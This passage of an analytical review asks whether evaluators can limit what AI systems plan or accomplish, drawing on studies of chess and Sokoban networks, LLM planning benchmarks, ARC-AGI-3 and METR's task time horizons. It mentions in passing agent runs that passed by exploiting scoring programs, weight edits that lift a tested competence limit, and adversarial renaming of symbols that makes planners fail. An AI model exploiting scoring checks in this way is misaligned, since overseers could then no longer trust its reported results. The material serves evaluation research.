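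In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how well a chess network without a search procedure handles positions unlike its training data. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to name Stockfish's best move. To ensure that some test positions were of a kind the network had never seen, they removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only when a pawn is promoted, such as those with three white queens. The network was able to choose illegal moves as well as legal ones.

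| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| More pieces of one type than normal | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

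The network's ability to play legal moves carried over much better than its ability to choose good ones. In the last set, White has about 70 legal moves in a typical position, so a random legal move would be in the top ten about as often as the network's move was. But agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure when several moves are equally good. On puzzles with the same kinds of extra pieces, where one move is clearly best, the network matched Stockfish 67.7% of the time, close to its 70.5% on ordinary puzzles.

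In full games, its relative strength at ordinary chess and Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, depended on the opponent. Against versions of Stockfish weakened to different levels, it was rated 214 points above level 1 at ordinary chess but 24 points below it at Chess960. Against people on Lichess, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, while people also rely on memorized openings.

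The hardest test was Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network had never been trained on this goal and could not be told about it. It came last among six programs, and its Lichess rating exceeded those of only 8.4% of players. But it still won at least 76 of its 500 tournament games, so an evaluator would have been wrong to assume that it would almost never achieve an unseen goal. It probably won these games because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too.

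These results may not hold for the stronger network of Ruoss and colleagues, because the network tested here plays only about as well as a typical Lichess user.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

Ruoss and colleagues' network might also search internally. When they trained small networks with the same number of parameters but different depths, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers and 81.3% with 16. The deeper network may have done better because its layers worked through a calculation step by step, but extra layers can help for other reasons.

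Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the internals of the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines its network with a tree search. They studied the network alone. It has 109 million parameters and is rated above 2600 on Lichess without any outside search. It keeps separate internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it has computed about a single square.

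"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports experiments on 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the changed position into a run on the original. The most revealing square was the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Doing the same to the most sensitive unrelated square would have taken it only to about 37%. A probe, which is a simple model trained to read one kind of fact from a network's activations, could identify that square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the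 network.

Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead. They reserve "search" for comparing several lines of play, which they didn't test. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found some evidence of comparison. In puzzles with two alternative lines, disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves. So it would be hard to certify that Leela's network contains no search. Jenner and colleagues note that Ruoss and colleagues' network may have learned something similar.

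A network can contain look-ahead without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. The signs of look-ahead were still there in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves, and 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice.

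When the researchers adjusted the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same kind of adjustment raised its score on a set of ordinary puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. An evaluator who tested only the unmodified network would have underestimated what it could do.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Two groups studied networks that learned the game purely from rewards, without being given a planning algorithm or a model of how the game works. Their networks have three layers, which run three times before each move, and a memory that carries over from one move to the next.

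The two groups used different definitions of planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model can extract it from the activations and if editing those activations changes the behaviour to match. To count as searching, the network must also compare several complete or partial plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence the agent's actions. This definition doesn't require the agent to have an explicit model of the world.

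Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square, yet the probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself. Plotted over the whole board, their readings form routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the readings first form a route that runs into an obstacle, then a longer one that works.

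Those examples are suggestive, but a network's activations might predict its route without causing it. To test this, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. Edits in the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. For pushing a box the long way, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

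Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction changed its movement as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if they counted success in any of the three alternative directions. Editing the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% of the time. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes will go.

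Extra time also improved the network's plans. The researchers repeatedly showed it the same board without carrying out its moves, and six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. On levels it solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Bush and colleagues saved copies of their agent throughout early training and found that thinking steps began to help reliably only once the probes could detect its plans.

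The network could also get extra thinking time on its own. At the start of a level it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Letting it pause for six thinking steps removed about 75% of this early circling. An evaluator who wants to limit thinking time therefore has to count the moves a system can waste as well as any pauses the evaluator allows.

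### A limit that moved and a verdict that changed

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested their 2024 network on levels larger than the 10 × 10 boards it was trained on. Its output stage accepted only that size, so they replaced it with a simple readout based on probes and changed nothing else. In one public collection, the network solved 45% of levels within the original size and 13% of those larger in both directions. On winding corridors, it solved every board up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, regardless of how many thinking steps it was given.

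That competence limit didn't last, though it looks unusually clear. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the same network builds its plans. Some activations store the direction in which a box should move from each square. Certain weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the dead end. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

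The researchers then multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.2 without retraining the network, and it solved winding corridors up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. The network had already been able to build much longer plans, but its signals faded before the paths were complete.

The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, partly because it found no record in the network of how good each plan was. The 2025 paper lists four ingredients of search: a representation of states, a model of which states an action leads to, a rule for deciding what to explore, and a value for choosing between plans. It finds at least a partial version of each in the network and calls the network a mesa-optimizer. The values don't include the penalty for each step, even though the training reward did. The network tends to choose shorter routes only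 because they usually connect first.

Anyone who had certified in 2024 that the network contained no search would have had to withdraw the certificate a year later, even though nobody had changed the network.

### Where certificates and limits disagree

An inspector could truthfully certify that the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues comes with no tree search, but whether it searches internally is unknown. Neither the certificate nor an answer to that question would prepare anyone for the network's grandmaster-level rating. A competence limit would be more useful, such as a requirement that the network score less than 10% against Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move. The limit would need to specify the opponent and the rules, because the ratings vary so much with both.

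Inspectors looking for a search mechanism would probably find one in the Sokoban network, at least under the 2025 definition. But the network has just 1.29 million parameters, can't do anything except play Sokoban, and solves only a small fraction of large levels. A ban on systems that contain search would cover this network but might not cover the much stronger chess network.

The corridor results also show that a competence limit found in testing can be removed by editing the network's weights. As tested, the network failed at 16 × 16 with any number of thinking steps, but someone who could edit its weights could get it to succeed at that size. If a limit is meant to hold after a model's weights are published or stolen, evaluators have to test whether such edits break it. The researchers knew which weights to change because they had studied the mechanism, so inspecting a network's internals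 may be more useful for finding out whether a competence limit can be broken than for certifying that search is absent.

### What small games can't show

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce planning without anyone building in a planner, but not how often this happens in general-purpose systems. Jenner and colleagues point out that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

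The methods also depend on the games being small and clearly structured. In both games, the researchers could link activations to particular squares of a board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban network's main memory by hand, but couldn't interpret 21 of them. A language model has far more activations and no board to match them against.

The limits are even harder to transfer beyond games. A chess engine can grade almost any move, but nobody has an equivalent for plans such as breaking into a company's computer systems. The games also have few actions and no tools, and each network had only one goal in training.

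Ruoss and colleagues argue that a network trained to copy a teacher is unlikely to become much better than the teacher, so the teacher's strength would roughly cap the network's. This is plausible when the teacher is one very strong engine, but it can fail when there are many weaker teachers. Mészáros and colleagues cite a transformer trained on human games that played better than any of the people in its data because it averaged out their individual mistakes. General-purpose models learn from the writing of millions of people, and developers then train many of these models further on rewards, which gives them no teacher to copy.

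## Planning tests on unfamiliar problems

Evaluators can test a game-playing network only on its own game and close variants, but they can give a language model any problem they can write down. Formal planning tasks are especially useful because one format covers puzzles, deliveries and lift control, and a program can check whether a proposed plan works.

### A planning task and its checker

A formal planning task has two parts, a domain and an instance. The domain lists the types of object, the facts that can hold and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The instance lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Researchers usually write both parts in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

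Suppose a truck and a parcel are in Leeds, a road joins Leeds to York, and the goal is to have the parcel in York. Loading requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same city, driving requires a road, and unloading requires the parcel to be in the truck. One valid plan is to load, drive and unload. A checker starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and then tests whether the goal holds. "Drive, unload" fails at the second action because the parcel was never loaded. "Load, drive" contains only legal actions but fails the goal test because the parcel is still in the truck.

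The checker accepts every plan that works, so evaluators don't need a reference answer. By contrast, grading chess moves by whether they match Stockfish's choice can count other good moves as wrong.

### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

An unfamiliar problem may be a new instance of a known domain, such as the same delivery rules with nine cities and thirty parcels. It may keep a known domain's rules but replace every name, so that "drive" becomes "xq7" and "parcel" becomes "vb2". Or the domain itself may be new, with actions whose preconditions and effects the system has never seen.

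New instances test whether a system can handle other sizes and layouts. Replacing the names tests how much it relies on words like "truck", whose everyday meaning suggests what to do. In a completely new domain, the system can't rely on what it has learned about particular actions.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a paper on test questions that end up in training data, similarly distinguishes exact copies, examples with the same meaning, and examples from the same distribution as the test. A renamed copy of a published task has the same meaning as the original. A model trained on thousands of delivery tasks has already seen the distribution of a freshly generated one, even though the new task is not an exact copy of anything. A task avoids all three kinds of overlap only if it comes from a new domain.

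### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that language models can now plan, although several studies in the early 2020s had concluded that they could not. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, serving sandwiches to children with allergies, running a lift and coordinating planetary rovers. The largest block-stacking tasks have 477 blocks and need plans of more than a thousand steps, whereas a widely used earlier test had at most five blocks.

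Each model received the domain, the task, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The researchers compared the models with three classical planners, which are search programs written for such tasks, and gave each planner 30 minutes per task. They then repeated the whole test with every action, fact and object renamed to a random string.

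| System | Solved, original names | Solved, names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks overall than Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner, but did worse in some domains. It solved 44 sandwich tasks against Scorpion Maidu's 23, and all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts, against 30. It solved only 16 rover tasks against 31, and also trailed in the lift, Sokoban and parcel-delivery domains. A single limit on "planning" would not account for these differences between domains.

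The models also found some very long plans, including a 1,729-step solution by GPT-5 to one lift task. But a lift can serve its passengers one at a time, so producing such a plan takes accurate bookkeeping more than foresight. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often uses a similar shortcut for stacking blocks, moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. This rule works for any number of blocks without comparing plans.

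### What the names contribute

The classical planners ignore names, so replacing the names did not change their results. On the renamed tasks, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. But Gemini used far more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it would probably have solved fewer with a tighter limit.

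In its reasoning, Gemini regularly identified four of the renamed domains from their rules alone: Blocksworld (the block-stacking domain), Sokoban, a floor-painting domain and parcel delivery. It never identified the other four. Its total fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If remembered strategies explained its high score, it should have done much worse in the domains it didn't recognize. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recalling familiar domains can't fully account for its ability.

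This evidence is good but not conclusive. A model can recognize a domain without writing that down, and all eight domains were public before the models were trained. Small differences may also be chance, since each model had one attempt per task. For example, Gemini solved four more delivery tasks after the renaming than before it.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) ruled out the possibility that new names also make a problem harder in some other way. The paper tested the model Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 block-stacking tasks with more and more of the action and fact names replaced, which left the shortest solution to each task unchanged. Qwen solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. With only 40 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last figures (52–80% and 26–55%) overlap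 slightly. Qwen never refused a task, so its success rate fell only because it wrote more invalid plans.

Debnath and colleagues measured structural difficulty separately, as the length of the shortest plan. A classical formula can estimate this length without solving the task, on the assumption that actions never undo anything. Across three domains, its ranking of tasks had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking, compared with 0.66 for counting objects. An evaluator could use the formula to match the difficulty of tests in different domains before running any model. But the researchers could check it only on tasks with solutions of at most 12 steps. A short solution also didn't guarantee that Qwen would find it. In a logistics domain, Qwen's success rate was near zero at every level of structural difficulty.

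The choice of replacement names matters too. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) used an optimization procedure to find names that make planning fail. These cut success by 70%, far more than other kinds of renaming did. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, by contrast, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write planning programs, and the models sometimes did better with meaningless symbols.

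A score on renamed tasks helps show how general a system's ability is, but it is the wrong score for a competence limit. Someone who wants a harmful plan can describe the problem in whatever words help the model most, so the limit has to hold for that wording.

### Wholly new domains

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a much smaller language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on tasks and solutions from ten competition domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new instances from those domains, but solved none of the 500 instances from Rover and Briefcase, two domains left out of this training.

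Its failed plans had the correct format and rarely broke a precondition, but they went round in loops or wandered without approaching the goal. Similarly, the chess network that Mészáros and colleagues tested still played mostly legal moves in strange positions, but far fewer good ones.

Belcamino and colleagues changed the training in three ways. They replaced the names, wrote the plans in a shorter format, and rewarded the model for plans that passed the checker instead of having it copy examples. Each version still solved at least 70% of tasks in the trained domains and none in the other two domains. The shorter format, which left the plans themselves unchanged, cut success at block-stacking from 90% to 4%. One would expect these results from a model that had learned a collection of narrow rules, some of them tied to the layout of the text.

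The result covers one small model and two test domains, and Belcamino and colleagues don't extend it to all trained planners. They suggest that training on many more domains might teach a model to plan in general. Both test domains are public, so the model's earlier training data may have included them. Larger models don't fail so completely on such problems. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 14 of the 45 rover tasks with no examples from that domain.

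A system without search can also succeed in new domains. In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) built a network that reads a domain's rules, the current state and the goal, then ranks the available actions and takes the top-ranked one. It describes each fact by which actions need, produce or remove it, rather than by its name. They trained the network on seven domains and tested it on an eighth, repeating this so that each of the eight was held out once. On average it solved 22.6% of the large tasks in the unseen domain, compared with 3.3% for random legal actions. Its results ranged from 4% in a logistics domain to 68% in Visitall, where an agent must visit a set of places.

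They also trained a control network that identified facts and actions by name, using the same data and architecture. In the training domains, the control solved 58.9% of tasks and GADAR solved 58.3%. The control solved none in unseen domains. More suitable inputs produced some success there from the same training data, so the control failed because of how it represented the problem.

### Why unseen goals separate bundles from planners

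An evaluator who tested those two networks only in familiar domains would have judged them equally capable. Harder tests of the same kind might not have helped. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) looks for programs proven to solve every task in a domain. In Spanner, such a program can pick up every spanner, walk to the gate and tighten the nuts one by one. This works for any number of nuts, so neither longer tasks nor fresh instances would reveal how narrow the program is. A parcel-delivery task would, because the program couldn't attempt it, while a general planner could as soon as it had the rules.

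Success on unseen goals is therefore the sharpest difference in behaviour between a narrow bundle and a general planner. This is a difference in breadth, and it doesn't show which mechanism a system uses. GADAR transfers between domains without search because they share structure. Picking up a ball and dropping it elsewhere has the same form as taking a passenger from one floor to another in a lift, so a policy can learn the pattern in one domain and use it in the other. Failure doesn't show that search is absent either, since Scorpion Maidu uses search and failed on 126 of the 360 tasks.

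This doesn't matter for a competence limit, which covers any mechanism. The difficulty is in finding goals that are really unseen.

### Why a disguise is hard to guarantee

Renaming has to preserve a problem's structure, or it would produce a different problem. But a model may be able to identify the problem from its structure alone, as Gemini did with Sokoban. A model can also recognise a test presented in a format that looks unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the foundation gave Gemini 3 a puzzle from an earlier test as a grid of numbers. The prompt named neither the test nor its colour code, but Gemini's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that test uses. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of the test's data.

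Evaluators can instead generate domains at random. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) did this in *Reasoning Core*, using actions called "action_0" and facts called "fluent_0", and found the resulting tasks challenging for GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. No model could have memorized these domains in advance. However, the researchers built the generator to supply unlimited training problems, and once a model has trained on enough of them, a new random domain comes from a familiar distribution. The training may also have made the model a better general planner, and its score alone would not separate that improvement from familiarity with the distribution.

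The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small studio to design new games by hand. The games contain no words or numbers, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. To check that two games are different enough, the designers ask whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. This is a sensible way to compare the games with one another, but nobody can run the same test against everything in a frontier model's training data.

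### What a score near zero supports

GPT-4.1 failed all 360 renamed planning tasks. This is strong statistical evidence about how that model does on such tasks with one attempt and no tools, but it was a poor predictor of how the next model would do. The version names of the models Corrêa and colleagues tested date GPT-4.1 to 14 April 2025 and GPT-5 to 7 August 2025. Less than four months after GPT-4.1, GPT-5 solved 152 of the renamed tasks and 205 of the originals, up from 0 and 20. GPT-3.5 had solved none of either. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement probably came from training GPT-5 to reason through problems.

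The foundation's new games have a similar history. Scores depend on how many levels a system completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. Frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% in the standard set-up. The model scored 99.9% when the software let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

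Some of the earlier low scores also understated what the models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, once it could use the same two features, completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved the same model's results further with software that has it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to its weights.

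These results also show a weakness in certifying what a network contains. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra, when it could run code, wrote its own search algorithms and planners for individual games. Even if an inspector correctly certified that a network contains no search, the system could still search by writing a program that does. A competence limit would cover this case if the evaluators had included code execution among the permitted resources.

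Current models still fail at some planning problems. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about topology, GPT-6 Astra solved 81.87% of the easy planning problems but only 17.73% of the hard ones. A developer could use the 17.73% score as evidence that planning is limited on this type of puzzle, but only for that model in that set-up. Evaluators would have to repeat the test for each new model, and whenever someone found a better way to run the old one.

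## How long a task a system can complete

A score on topology puzzles covers only those puzzles. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI agents, compares systems across many kinds of computer work by measuring how long each task takes a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model spends on them, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

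### Timing people, running models, fitting a curve

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to about 30 hours, and each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If there are no reliable timings, an expert estimates the length.

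METR then connects the model to software that gives it tools, and adjusts this setup using a small, separate set of tasks. Next, the model makes six independent attempts at every task in the main set, within a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring program, and correct the scores of those attempts.

Finally, METR fits a curve for the model's success rate on a task that takes people time t:

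success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Doubling the task length always lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by β × ln 2. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

If a system has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 (an illustrative figure) each time task length doubles, its 80% horizon is only 24 minutes. A 64-hour task is 32 times as long as the 50% horizon, or five doublings, so the log-odds are −3 and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%.

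The low end of the curve matters most for a competence limit. In this example, the success rate falls below 1% only for tasks longer than about 400 hours, and below 0.1% only for tasks longer than about 5,800 hours, nearly three years of full-time work. METR's longest task is about 30 hours, so setting either limit would require extrapolation.

### Running out of hard tasks

Measuring a system's horizon reliably requires enough tasks that the system fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on this suite (95% interval 170 to 729).

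Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the task suite being nearly saturated. An evaluator could be fairly confident that the horizon was above five hours, but could not say that it was below sixty.

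On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but did not get one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misinterpret nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on poor measures of success. These are sensible reasons for doubt, but not a measured success rate. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks,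 a questionnaire and an interview.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next set of results, published on 20 November. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so METR has extended the scale mainly by asking people how long a task would take instead of timing them.

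At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. In the worked example, a developer might accept a 4.7% success rate on 64-hour tasks. If the slope stayed the same, a model released a year later would succeed on 27% of those tasks, and one released after 18 months would succeed on 50%.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

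These results are too limited for a developer to base a competence limit on weak judgment, though a developer might want to because many harmful projects would seem to need good judgment. The results come from only a few tasks, people have to grade them, and the models' grades improved noticeably within a year.

Models also seem to do worse at ordinary work than in tests. Faisal reports that OpenAI found its models less successful on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is too large to ignore, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratios, because METR didn't measure the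 extrapolated horizons.

If METR's tests overstate what a system can do in ordinary work, an upper limit based on them includes a safety margin only for harmful goals that are as messy as that work. Breaking into a computer may be more like METR's tests than like an engineer's working day, because an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt succeeded.

### How much depends on the analysis

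A March 2026 note from METR examines how much the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 changes under other reasonable analytic choices. Excluding the publicly available tasks cuts it from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The human times are noisy too. In 80% of cases, one person's time is within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and an expert's estimate is within a factor of four. The longest times in noisy data are probably too long, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might shorten them by about 30%, though according to the note the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. The choice of tasks matters most, and often leaves the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each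 direction.

More strangely, failing a few very easy tasks raises a model's predicted success on long ones, because it makes the fitted curve shallower. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it did not, its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon would almost double, to more than two hours. If we put these figures into METR's formula, predicted success on a 120-hour task drops from roughly 20% to roughly 8%. A limit on three-week tasks would therefore depend partly on whether the model had failed tasks that take a few minutes.

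The shape of the curve is another choice. METR's note also fitted a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis and treats failure at a task as a death. It predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit about as well as the logistic curve did. The two curves below have the same 2-hour horizon and the same steepness at that point.

| Human time for the task | Success, logistic curve | Success, Weibull curve |
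|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 19% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 8% |
| 64 hours | 4.7% | 0.24% |

The curves are hard to tell apart for tasks of up to eight hours, but at 64 hours they differ by a factor of 20. A Cauchy curve, which METR also tried, would give a 13% success rate at 64 hours. A developer who claimed a success rate below 1% on such tasks would be relying more on the choice of curve than on any test.

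Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve instead, and their models predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures they used. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

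They see no reason to assume that the relationship stays straight for tasks longer than METR's. This matters a great deal for safety margins. If difficulty were flat between, say, 40 and 400 hours, a small improvement could let a system complete tasks across the whole range, and a single new model could eliminate a tenfold margin.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at the same task agree more often than METR's method predicts. A system either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one in 83% of cases, compared with a predicted rate of about 60%. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its horizon. It always succeeds at about a third of them, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

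A 5% success rate on long tasks could mean that the system reliably completes one in twenty of those tasks, and a developer can't tell from the average whether the harmful goal is among them.

The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through METR's calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

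### Whether errors pile up

If errors compound, task length alone might limit what a system can do. We can't tell from a horizon curve whether errors compound. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a 90% risk. The average success rate is then 50% on one-hour tasks, 41% on two-hour tasks and 37% on three-hour tasks. If we read these figures as the course of a single task, the risk of failure seems to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second and 11% in the third. The risk within each task is actually constant, and it seems to fall only because almost all the longer tasks that the system completes are from the easy half.

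Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic horizon curve with β no greater than 1 could come from tasks whose risk of failure stays constant, or from tasks whose risk rises as the work goes on. This includes the 2-hour example, where β = 0.87.

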